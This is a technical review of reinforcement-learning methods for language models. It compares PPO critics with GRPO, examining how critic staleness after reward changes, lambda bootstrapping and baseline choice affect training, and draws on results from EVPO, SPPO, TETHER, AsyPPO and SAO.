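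Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, train the critic more by keeping a buffer of recent responses and using each one up to about twice. They argue that critics tolerate old data better than policies do. This is reasonable while only the policy is changing. After the reward function changes, though, the critic would keep training on the old rewards until the system cleared or rescored the buffer.

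Raising the critic's learning rate is simpler. *VAPO* sets it to twice the policy's so that the critic can keep up with the policy, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* sets it to ten times the policy's. A higher rate makes the critic's predictions noisier, but developers usually know when they have changed the reward, so they could raise the rate only until the critic recovers.

Developers who measure explained variance against bootstrapped targets can wrongly conclude that the critic has recovered. In the *Best Practice Critic Optimization* experiments with $\lambda=0.99$, explained variance measured this way quickly approached 1 while the policy's training was still unstable. The targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which were easy to match. A critic that had learned nothing about a new reward function could score highly for the same reason. Comparing the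 critic's predictions with observed rewards avoids this problem.

### Reducing the bias from bootstrapping

*VAPO* introduced the length-adaptive $\lambda$ described earlier, $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ tokens. Each advantage weights successive TD errors by $1,\lambda,\lambda^2$ and so on. These weights sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)=\alpha H$, so the advantage depends mainly on a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response. *VAPO* uses $\alpha=0.05$, which gives a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing the length adaptation lowered the AIME score from 60 to 45.

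These settings offer little protection against a ranking shift. With $\alpha=0.05$, the observed reward is weighted by about two billionths at the first token. In the example of X and Y, the advantage has the right sign only where that weight exceeds one half, which is the last 3.5% of the response. In a 10,000-token response, that is the last 350 tokens, compared with the last 14 at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. A policy that chose its method near the start would still learn the wrong one. The 15-point gain came in a setting with a well-trained critic and a fixed reward, where relying on the critic's predictions does less harm.

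Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, remove bootstrapping altogether. Their critic sees only the prompt $x$ and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A=R-V_\phi(x)$$

An outdated prediction only adds noise, as in PPO at $\lambda=1$. Like GRPO, the method does not assign credit to individual tokens, but it needs only one response per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

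| Method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| GRPO, eight responses per prompt | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| SPPO | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.56% |

The researchers attribute PPO's weakness partly to bias from GAE, but their PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, where the critic's errors cause no such bias. SPPO must therefore outperform PPO for another reason, possibly because its critic has an easier task. PPO's critic barely distinguished correct from incorrect responses until the last few tokens, so its intermediate predictions may have added more noise than information. PPO trained with SPPO's critic loss was as unstable as ordinary PPO, so changing the loss was not enough.

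SPPO's critic also had large errors without any change in rewards. On 200 prompts with 64 attempts each, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the policy's success rates. It predicted about 0.5 for prompts the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always solved. The error of about 0.5 on the hardest prompts is as large as the error from staleness in the earlier example, where the success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.4. On prompts like these, fixing staleness would help less than improving the critic's fit.

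A small critic takes less compute to refit. The 1.5-billion-parameter critic worked at least as well as the 7-billion-parameter one and reduced memory use by 12.8%.

### Deciding when to use the critic

EVPO, Pan and colleagues' method, keeps a critic but ignores it when its explained variance is zero or negative. The argument for this rule comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining two noisy estimates of the same quantity. Here the quantity is the true value of a state, and the estimates are the critic's prediction and the mean reward of the batch. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors and $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, which measures how badly a single average describes them all. The best combination is then

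$$b(s)=(1-K)\,V_\phi(s)+K\,\bar R,\qquad K=\frac{P_A}{P_A+P_B}$$

Calculating $K$ requires the true values, which nobody knows. But if $N$ is the variance that comes from chance after a given state, and the critic's errors are independent of that chance, then

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{P_A+N}{P_B+N}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+N}$$

Explained variance is therefore positive exactly when $P_A<P_B$, or equivalently when $K$ is below one half. EVPO rounds $K$ to 0 or 1, using only the critic at 0 and only the mean reward at 1.

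The formula for $K$ also assumes that the two estimates have unrelated errors. A critic like SPPO's, whose predictions are too close to the average, errs in the same direction as the batch mean. The best mixture then gives the batch mean less weight than the formula does. The choice between using only the critic and using only the batch mean is still correct, because it depends only on which variance is smaller.

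Pan and colleagues tested EVPO with 3-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop (a simulated online shop), and with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table gives each method's best validation success rate during training.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
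| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO did best on all four tasks, whether PPO or GRPO was the stronger alternative. Each score comes from only 32 test problems with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 all did worse than a threshold of zero. On most tasks, EVPO used the critic more often as training went on. On FrozenLake, it began to use the critic less after about 80 steps, around the time the policy stopped improving, so the rule can respond when a critic gets worse partway through a run.

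EVPO would not respond to a pure level shift. Suppose a batch contains two equally common kinds of state, whose true values fall from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.6 while the critic still predicts the old values. Its errors are all 0.3, so their variance is zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, $P_B$ is 0.04 and $N$ is 0.20, which gives an explained variance of 0.17. EVPO keeps using the critic, although the batch mean would now be the better baseline.

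| Baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct critic | 0.20 |
| Best mixture of stale critic and batch mean | 0.23 |
| Batch mean | 0.24 |
| Stale critic (EVPO's choice) | 0.29 |

EVPO calculates explained variance separately for the responses to each prompt, so it would also miss level shifts that differ between prompts. It would detect a large ranking shift, which makes explained variance negative. Using the version of explained variance based on mean squared error would make the rule work for level shifts. In the example, this version equals −0.21, so EVPO would switch to the batch mean.

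TETHER, from *Le Critique*, uses squared error in this way and allows intermediate mixtures. Its baseline gives a weight $\rho$ to the critic and $1-\rho$ to the mean reward of the other responses in the group. After each batch, it finds the $\rho$ that would have best predicted the rewards and moves a running value of $\rho$ 5% of the way towards it. It uses the new running value only on the next batch, to avoid biasing the policy update.

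In the level-shift example, the best weight for the critic is about 0.31, but TETHER's running value takes about 14 updates to move halfway to a new target. A critic with $\eta=0.1$ would remove three quarters of its error in that time, so after a sudden change TETHER's weight would be more out of date than the critic itself. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that EVPO may work better when the critic changes too quickly for the running value to follow. Every TETHER run starts with a weight of zero, and resetting the weight to zero when the reward changes would avoid the lag.

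In tests with 4-billion-parameter models and $\lambda=1$, TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat a group mean on generated reasoning puzzles and formal mathematics, matched it on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and did worse than it on Sudoku.

The ordinary critic did worst on Sudoku, yet TETHER ended up giving its critic more weight there than on any other task, so the critic's predictions must eventually have become useful. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that relying on a poor critic early in training set the policy back, and that the critic's later accuracy did not repair the damage. If they are right, a temporary error in the baseline can do lasting harm even without bootstrapping.

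### Critics that see the answer

The critic runs only during training, so it can use information the policy does not have. *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* both give it the reference answer, so it only has to predict whether a response will reach that answer. At $\lambda=1$, this adds no bias as long as the extra information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer meets this condition, but feedback on the finished response does not.

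In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, critics with extra information led to higher rewards than ordinary critics or group means in every setting. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the completed grid. However, the comparison with group means did not control for computing power. On the reasoning puzzles, for example, the critic-based runs used four eight-GPU machines and the group-mean runs used two. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) finds that another such critic's predictions follow success rates estimated by sampling more closely than an ordinary PPO critic's do.

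Better predictions did not always produce a better policy. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, the critic that saw the answers sped up training on 1,460 problems, but accuracy on new problems started to decline sooner. With 40,300 problems, it improved both training speed and accuracy on new problems. When a language model graded open-ended responses against a rubric, showing the rubric to the critic raised its explained variance without improving the policy.

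A critic that sees the answer can still go stale. If $q$ is the information it receives, its target is

$$V_k(s,q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\left[R_k(x,y;q)\right]$$

A change in $q$ reaches the critic immediately through its input, but a change in the policy $\pi_k$ or the rule $R_k$ does not. If developers correct a wrong answer key, a critic that has learned to compare responses with the key could raise its prediction for the right answer before any retraining. A critic that has memorised how often the policy succeeds on that problem would not, and it might well have memorised this because each problem had always come with the same key. If developers instead raise the pass threshold or retrain a reward model, the reference answer stays the same and the critic's input does not reflect the change.

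In one experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critic the other three responses in the group along with their rewards. Such a critic's input includes current rewards, whatever caused them to change. If the whole group's rewards fell, the critic could in principle lower its predictions at once, as a group mean does, while still estimating how promising each partial response is. It might fail if the new rewards were unlike any it had trained on.

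### Several small critics

Averaging the predictions of several critics reduces errors that differ between them. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that two critics with the same starting weights and training data made nearly identical predictions, so averaging them achieved little. Their method, AsyPPO, splits the responses to each prompt between the critics. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could not reliably guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, but two trained this way could. AsyPPO used about 20% less memory than PPO with a full-sized critic. Using more than two critics helped little, but making the critics larger kept improving the results.

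Averaging two critics, each trained on half the responses, does not help much with staleness, because a reward change makes both critics wrong in the same direction. If each critic's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part with variance $v$, averaging reduces the variance to $v/2$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. Training each critic on only half the responses may also slow its recovery.

AsyPPO also uses agreement between the critics as a sign that the policy has little left to learn from a state. It leaves the 20% of states with the closest predictions out of the policy update, which improved learning when the reward was fixed. After a reward change, however, two critics can agree closely on a value that is no longer correct. AsyPPO could then leave out some of the states where the policy most needs to change.

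## PPO and GRPO in controlled comparisons

Even when the reward function stays fixed, PPO's critic lags slightly behind the changing policy. GRPO avoids this lag because it has no critic, but it isn't consistently better than PPO. PPO usually leads with small batches and keeps its lead longer on long tasks. GRPO usually leads with large batches if PPO relies heavily on its critic's intermediate predictions.

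### Batch size and bootstrapping

Wei and colleagues at Scale AI ran the largest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective, starting policy and number of responses per batch. The methods differed in how they calculated advantages and how many responses they sampled per prompt.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
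|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Responses per batch | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, where the agent swings up and balances a pole, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Both gave a single reward at the end of each episode, as in most language-model training.

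PPO used the length-adaptive $\lambda$ described earlier, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. In a long response, these values give the observed reward a weight of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51, respectively, at the first token, so PPO bootstraps heavily at 0.1 and much less at 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows average test scores, in per cent, for the two language-model settings.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
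|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
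| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Wei and colleagues counted a lead only if the gap exceeded twice its standard error. By that standard, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO on mathematics at a batch size of 1,024 and tied with the other two versions at the largest batch size. On the terminal tasks, all three methods tied at a batch size of 2,048.

The control tasks followed a similar pattern. At the largest batch size, GRPO led heavily bootstrapped PPO in five of six settings, but led the more lightly bootstrapped versions in only six of twelve comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. In Pendulum with $\alpha=0.1$, it took the lead at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at a batch size of 65,536.

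Noise in the group mean can explain part of PPO's lead in the smallest mathematics batches. At a batch size of 4, GRPO used groups of two, which by the earlier formula doubles the mean squared advantage compared with a perfect baseline for each prompt. In the terminal tasks, GRPO's groups of 16 increase it by only about 7%, so PPO's lead there must have other causes. A batch of 128 covered 128 tasks under PPO but only 8 under GRPO, and PPO's critic could also give credit to individual steps. The experiment does not separate the effect of covering more tasks from that of step-level credit.

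A critic can save computing time when batches are small. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which the PPO runs shared. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computing time.

These results suggest that a critic's ordinary lag behind a changing policy need not make PPO worse than GRPO, at least if the critic is well prepared. In the language-model runs, the critic was trained before the policy, learned only from observed rewards, and had access to privileged information such as reference answers. A sudden reward change could make much of that preparation obsolete. For the terminal tasks, pretraining used 250 batches of 64 attempts, or 16,000 attempts. Repeating it after a reward change would take as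 many attempts as 125 PPO updates with batches of 128.

Each terminal-task configuration used only one training seed, so the reported standard errors cover variation between evaluations but not between training runs. Each language-model setting also used only one starting model. The crossover came later in terminal tasks than in mathematics, but this could have several causes because the tasks differed in more than length.

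### Alignment and noise scale

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by separating the average direction of a gradient estimate from its noise. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one response. Alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient, and the noise scale $\nu$ compares the estimate's variance $V$ with the squared length of its average:

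$$c=\cos\left(\mathbb E[\hat g],g\right),\qquad \nu=\frac{V}{\|\mathbb E[\hat g]\|^2}$$

For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose, for example, that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000.

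| Batch size | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 65,536 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

PPO is better below a batch size of about 4,333 and GRPO is better above it. In general, suppose GRPO has both the better alignment and the larger noise scale, and let $m=(c_{\text{GRPO}}/c_{\text{PPO}})^2$. The crossover is then at

$$B^*=\frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-m\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{m-1}$$

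If $B^*$ is negative, GRPO is better at every batch size.

Under the conditions given earlier, a stale critic at $\lambda=1$ raises the noise scale but leaves the alignment at 1. With bootstrapping, staleness can also lower the alignment, and makes it negative if tokens like the early choice between methods X and Y dominate the gradient.

To measure alignment, Wei and colleagues froze control policies at different points in training and estimated each true gradient from about two million attempts. They then applied both PPO's and GRPO's advantage formulas to each policy. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's between updates 500 and 5,000, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. The formula for the cosine predicted the measured values with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

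The gradient estimates from heavily bootstrapped PPO also became less aligned with the true gradient as training went on. The critic could have fallen further behind the policy, or it could have fitted later policies badly however long it trained. The true gradient may also have shrunk as the policy improved, so that even a constant bias would have turned the estimate further away from it. Refitting the critic at each frozen policy and measuring the alignment again would show how much staleness contributed.

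In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Light bootstrapping therefore barely helped there, and it could do harm if the rewards changed. In the X and Y example, $\alpha=1.5$ almost exactly cancels the signal for the early choice after the reversal, while $\lambda=1$ keeps the correct sign on average. Wei and colleagues did not test $\lambda=1$ with language models.

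One of their measurements also indicates how much noise a bad baseline can add. For Pendulum's initial policy with five actions, the gradient estimate had a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline, compared with 10 for GRPO. Having no baseline is equivalent to a critic stuck at zero with $\lambda=1$. In the earlier example of a success rate falling from 0.9 to 0.4, the noise only doubled. It grew far more in Pendulum because the rewards were large compared with the differences between attempts. A level shift therefore harms PPO most when it is large compared with the usual spread of rewards, unless batch normalisation removes it.

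### PPO with a fixed λ

In the *DeepSeek-R1* comparison described earlier, PPO performed much worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$ but not at $\lambda=1$. The researchers used MATH, a set of competition math problems, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model that uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest why $\lambda=0.95$ did so badly. For a 200-token response, $\lambda=0.95$ is equivalent to $\alpha=0.1$, the heaviest bootstrapping they used, and for a 1,000-token response it is equivalent to $\alpha=0.02$, which is five times heavier. Training on long mathematical solutions at $\lambda=0.95$ therefore depends on the critic more than any language-model run in their study did.

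Since changing $\lambda$ removed most of the gap, PPO's weakness probably came from how it used the critic. The reward function did not change, so the result is weak evidence about how much of the critic's error came from staleness. A critic that had never been accurate could cause the same gap.

Setting $\lambda=1$ does not guarantee stable training. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, PPO with $\lambda=1$ became unstable when trained on four problems, and its returns began to grow exponentially around step 100. PPO with $\lambda<1$ was stable in runs on eight problems. The runs used different problems, so the comparison does not isolate $\lambda$. If the only reward is a bounded one at the end of the response, returns at $\lambda=1$ should also stay bounded. Exponential growth therefore suggests another cause, such as a penalty included in the reward or an implementation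 that uses the critic's prediction when a response is cut off.

### Multilingual tool use

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools when users write in languages other than English. Models often chose the right tool but filled in its arguments in the wrong language. For example, a model might respond to a Spanish request by searching for "gluten-free bread", which fails if the system expects Spanish.

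The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with PPO and GRPO, using the same rewards for both. The table gives the share of test cases in which the whole tool call was correct. The last three rows appear to describe the same configuration, but their results differ.

| Comparison | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal training, more familiar tools | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Equal training, mostly new tools | 42.7% | 37.8% |
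| Main comparison of algorithms | 66.9% | 58.4% |
| Test of token weighting, with normal weights | 55.3% | 45.4% |
| Stability analysis, with normal weights | 55.3% | 58.4% |

GRPO led by almost 10 percentage points in one of the last three rows and trailed by 3 in another. It was consistently better at using the right language, but the size of its overall advantage is unclear.

Chauhan and colleagues attribute the gap to normalisation. PPO normalised its advantages over a batch of different prompts, while GRPO compared responses to the same prompt. They did not test this explanation, and their experiments changed more than the normalisation, since PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled eight. A direct test would keep everything else fixed and either normalise GRPO's advantages over the batch, or sample several responses per prompt for PPO and normalise within each group.

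In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues tripled the reward on the tokens that contained argument values. PPO's share of correct calls fell from 45.4% to 25.9%, while GRPO's rose slightly, from 55.3% to 55.9%. They again blame batch normalisation. Another possible explanation is that the critic fitted its target poorly, because the weighting makes that target differ sharply between neighbouring tokens. The reward weights stayed the same throughout the run, so this would be a problem of fit rather than of a shifting reward. Measuring the critic's error could show whether it occurred.

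### GRPO in classical control

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared the methods on five standard control tasks, with ten seeds each. PPO used $\lambda=0.95$ and a discount factor of 0.99. It clearly beat GRPO and every other method without a critic on all the tasks except CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. There, PPO often reached the maximum score and then rapidly got worse. The researchers suspect too many updates, and they did not tune PPO to avoid the problem.

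These results show that PPO can do well with $\lambda=0.95$ while the policy keeps changing. But the critic's errors were easier to correct than in language-model training, because most of these tasks give rewards throughout an episode. At $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage includes most of the rewards from the next few steps, which can correct an outdated prediction. In a long response with a single reward at the end, the early tokens get almost no such correction.

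The comparison also put GRPO at a disadvantage. Its groups combined episodes from different starting positions, so the group mean was a worse baseline than the mean of several responses to one prompt. This may be why groups of 8 usually did better than larger ones. GRPO also updated only after complete episodes, while PPO updated every 128 steps. In HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, PPO made about eight times as many updates from the same amount of experience.

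One alternative baseline was a running average that kept 90% of its old value at each update. It lagged, but performed about as well as the mean of the current batch. This suggests that a small lag in a baseline does little harm without bootstrapping. The evidence is weak, though, because even a random baseline gave similar results, so these tasks may not have been sensitive to baseline quality.

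### Why GLM-5.2 returned to a critic

The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the new model's tasks were so long that the team had to divide each attempt into pieces. GRPO needs comparable attempts to average, and pieces from different attempts may start from very different situations, whereas a critic can evaluate each piece by itself.

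This reason has nothing to do with how quickly a critic adapts to new rewards. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2*, gives a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 63.5 for GLM-5.1. But according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Z.ai also changed the model's architecture, so GLM-5.2's benchmark results cannot show how much the critic helped.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes SAO, which Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2. SAO samples one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as the attempt finishes. It uses $\alpha=1.5$ for the policy, trains the critic on observed rewards and updates the critic twice per batch. It leaves a token out of the policy update if the token's probability under the current policy differs too much from its probability under the policy that generated it.

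The SAO experiments used a model with 30 billion parameters. GRPO also used SAO's token filter, which makes the comparison fairer. BeyondAIME is a harder mathematics benchmark, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | – |
| GRPO with SAO's token filter | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
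| SAO with one critic update per batch | 95.0% | 69.8% | – |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

On the two mathematics tests, most of the gap between GRPO and SAO disappeared once GRPO used the same token filter. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores come from before the collapse. GRPO with the filter kept up with SAO until about step 400.

The second critic update raised SAO's BeyondAIME score by 5 percentage points. Without it, SAO scored slightly lower than GRPO with the filter. After about step 400, the critic's explained variance was also much higher with two updates than with one. This is some of the best evidence that a critic's lag behind a changing policy can matter, but the experiment did not separate lag from a generally poor fit, which a second update can also reduce.

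*Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) adopts SAO's advantage estimator for software agents because repeated attempts at each task are expensive. It describes this choice as an engineering trade-off and does not claim that the method is generally better than GRPO.

### SAO without a pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic, so Bai and colleagues built LiSAO, a version without one, and compared it with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained the model with each method for 500 steps on mathematics problems, in one setting with text alone and in another with a Python tool. They also tested Li²SAO, which begins with group-relative advantages and switches to the critic once its predictions are good enough. The table gives the average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

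| Method | Text only, step 100 | Text only, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

LiSAO started slowly both with text alone and with the Python tool, but overtook GRPO with the tool. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. When policy training began at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 with text alone and −5 with the tool. Explained variance reached zero at around step 30 and step 36, respectively.

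This explanation fits the tool runs better than the text-only runs. In the latter, LiSAO's training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. The early damage might have taken time to show up in accuracy, but a critic that predicted returns only slightly better than a constant would could also have limited the policy's improvement.

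These figures also give a rough estimate of how quickly a language-model critic learns. The variance of the critic's errors is four times that of the returns when explained variance is −3, and equal to it when explained variance is zero. The standard deviation of the errors therefore halved in about 20 updates, which corresponds to a rate $\eta$ of about 0.03. The tool runs give nearly the same rate. The true rate is probably higher, because the measured errors include random variation in outcomes that no critic could predict. At $\eta=0.03$, removing 90% of an error would take about 76 updates, compared with 22 at the rate of 0.1 used in earlier examples. A critic that is stale after a reward change may learn at a different rate, because it already has useful features.

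Li²SAO's early group phase would also help after a reward change, because group-relative advantages use the new rewards immediately. But the method switches to the critic and never switches back, so developers would have to restart the group phase themselves when they changed the reward.

### A reward change during SAO training

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* also includes a test in which the reward function changed during training. The policy chose one of three listed styles and wrote text in it. A language model judge gave a reward of 1 if the text was good and in the preferred style, and 0 otherwise. The preferred style changed from cute to chuunibyou (a melodramatic style named after a Japanese term for adolescent fantasies), and later to classical. These were abrupt ranking shifts, because text that had earned a reward of 1 now earned 0.

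The researchers compared SAO with a method whose baseline was the average of the 128 most recent rewards. Both recovered after each change, but SAO recovered faster and reached higher rewards. Training with a learned critic can therefore recover quickly from a ranking shift, even with some bootstrapping. With $\alpha=1.5$, an exact reversal should at first leave little signal about which style to choose, so the fast recovery suggests that the critic adapted quickly. Style is easy to recognise from the first few words, which may have helped.

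The researchers attribute the running average's slower recovery to old rewards in its window. If this test used batches of 128, as their mathematics runs did, a single new batch would have replaced the whole window, so old rewards could explain only a very short delay. SAO's critic could also assign different values to different prompts and to different parts of a response, while the running average gave them all the same value. This could explain the slower recovery even if the average did not lag.

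The test simulated online use, where each prompt gets only one response, so it did not include GRPO. It also did not compare SAO's critic with one refitted to the new rewards, so it cannot show how much the stale critic slowed SAO's recovery.
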